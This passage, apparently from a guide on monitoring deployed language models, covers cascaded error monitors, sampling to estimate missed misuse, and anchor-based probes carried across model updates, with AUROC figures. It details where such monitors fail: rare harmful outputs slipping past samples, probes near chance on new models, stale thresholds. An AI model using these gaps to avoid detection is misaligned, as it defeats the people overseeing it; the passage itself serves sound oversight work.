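In Moslonka and colleagues' tests, entropy scores had AUROCs of about 0.8 on trivia questions. By this estimate, such a score would spare the customer only about a third of the text monitor's work. If the text monitor could check only 10% of the good answers, the cascade would catch fewer than half of the errors. Real scores don't follow perfect bell curves, so the customer should measure these shares on labelled answers. A small text monitor is cheap enough to run on every short answer, and a first stage is worth building only if the second one is expensive to run.

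The customer also needs to know what the first stage misses. For factual errors, sending a random 1% of the cleared answers to the text monitor gives a good estimate, because errors are common. This doesn't work for rare misuse. If the first stage cleared a million answers a day and five of them were harmful, a 1% sample would contain a harmful one about every 20 days. Regularly running known harmful examples through the first stage is more informative, though it tests only for the kinds of misuse the customer already knows about.

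### After a model update

A provider usually refits a probe when the model changes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes a way to keep the old probe.

Their method describes each text by how it relates to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. The operator runs the anchors through a model once and stores their activations. For a new text x, the software computes the angle between its activation vector g(x) and that of each anchor aᵢ:

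rᵢ = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

With 300 anchors, each text is represented by 300 angles, which the probe takes as input instead of the activations. Suppose one model represents a text as (1, 0) and an anchor as (0.6, 0.8), while another represents them as (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). An ordinary probe trained on the first model would give wrong results on the second, but the angle between the text and the anchor is 53° in both. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they don't have to match up layers.

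Moving the probe to a new model requires one pass over the anchors and no labels. Bakker and Louizos tested this on models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The table compares an anchor-based probe trained on the monitored model with one trained on a different model.

| Task | AUROC, same model | AUROC, carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU questions | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA questions | 0.891 | 0.731 |
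| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correctness of a maths solution in progress | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The TruthfulQA and MMLU figures are for two-option questions. Ordinary probes transferred between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance, although the models have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length.

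The results were much less reliable on models from outside the original group. For unsafe answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the AUROC was 0.575 on BeaverTails prompts and 0.669 on Toxic-chat prompts. The BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because few of the newer models' answers were unsafe. In mathematics, a probe carried over to GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.524, close to chance, while one trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the activations contained information that the older probe didn't pick up. Bakker and Louizos also found that recall at a 10% false-positive rate, which matters more for an alarm than AUROC does, fell by more than the AUROCs suggest.

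Reusing a probe after an update is more promising when the update is small. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models after training the probes, the anchor-based probes held up better than ordinary ones. A provider could use an anchor-based probe for the first days after a release while it collects labels for a new one, but it would still need to set a new threshold.

Logprob monitors need less work, but if the new model is more confident about everything, the old entropy threshold will miss most errors. The customer therefore has to reset the threshold using the new model's answers, and a classifier fitted to logprobs needs retesting on labelled ones. After an announced update, tests that detect changes in the served model need only a new baseline. The update may also remove logprobs, as the move to GPT-6 Astra did.

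When the monitored model is updated, a customer using output embeddings keeps the same embedding model but replaces the reference set, because longer answers or more lists would move even good answers away from the old centroid. The customer should send a fixed set of prompts to the new model, have someone check the answers, and compute a new centroid and threshold from them. A classifier trained to recognise harmful content may still work after the update, since the content it looks for hasn't changed, but the customer should recheck its false-positive rate on the new model's style.
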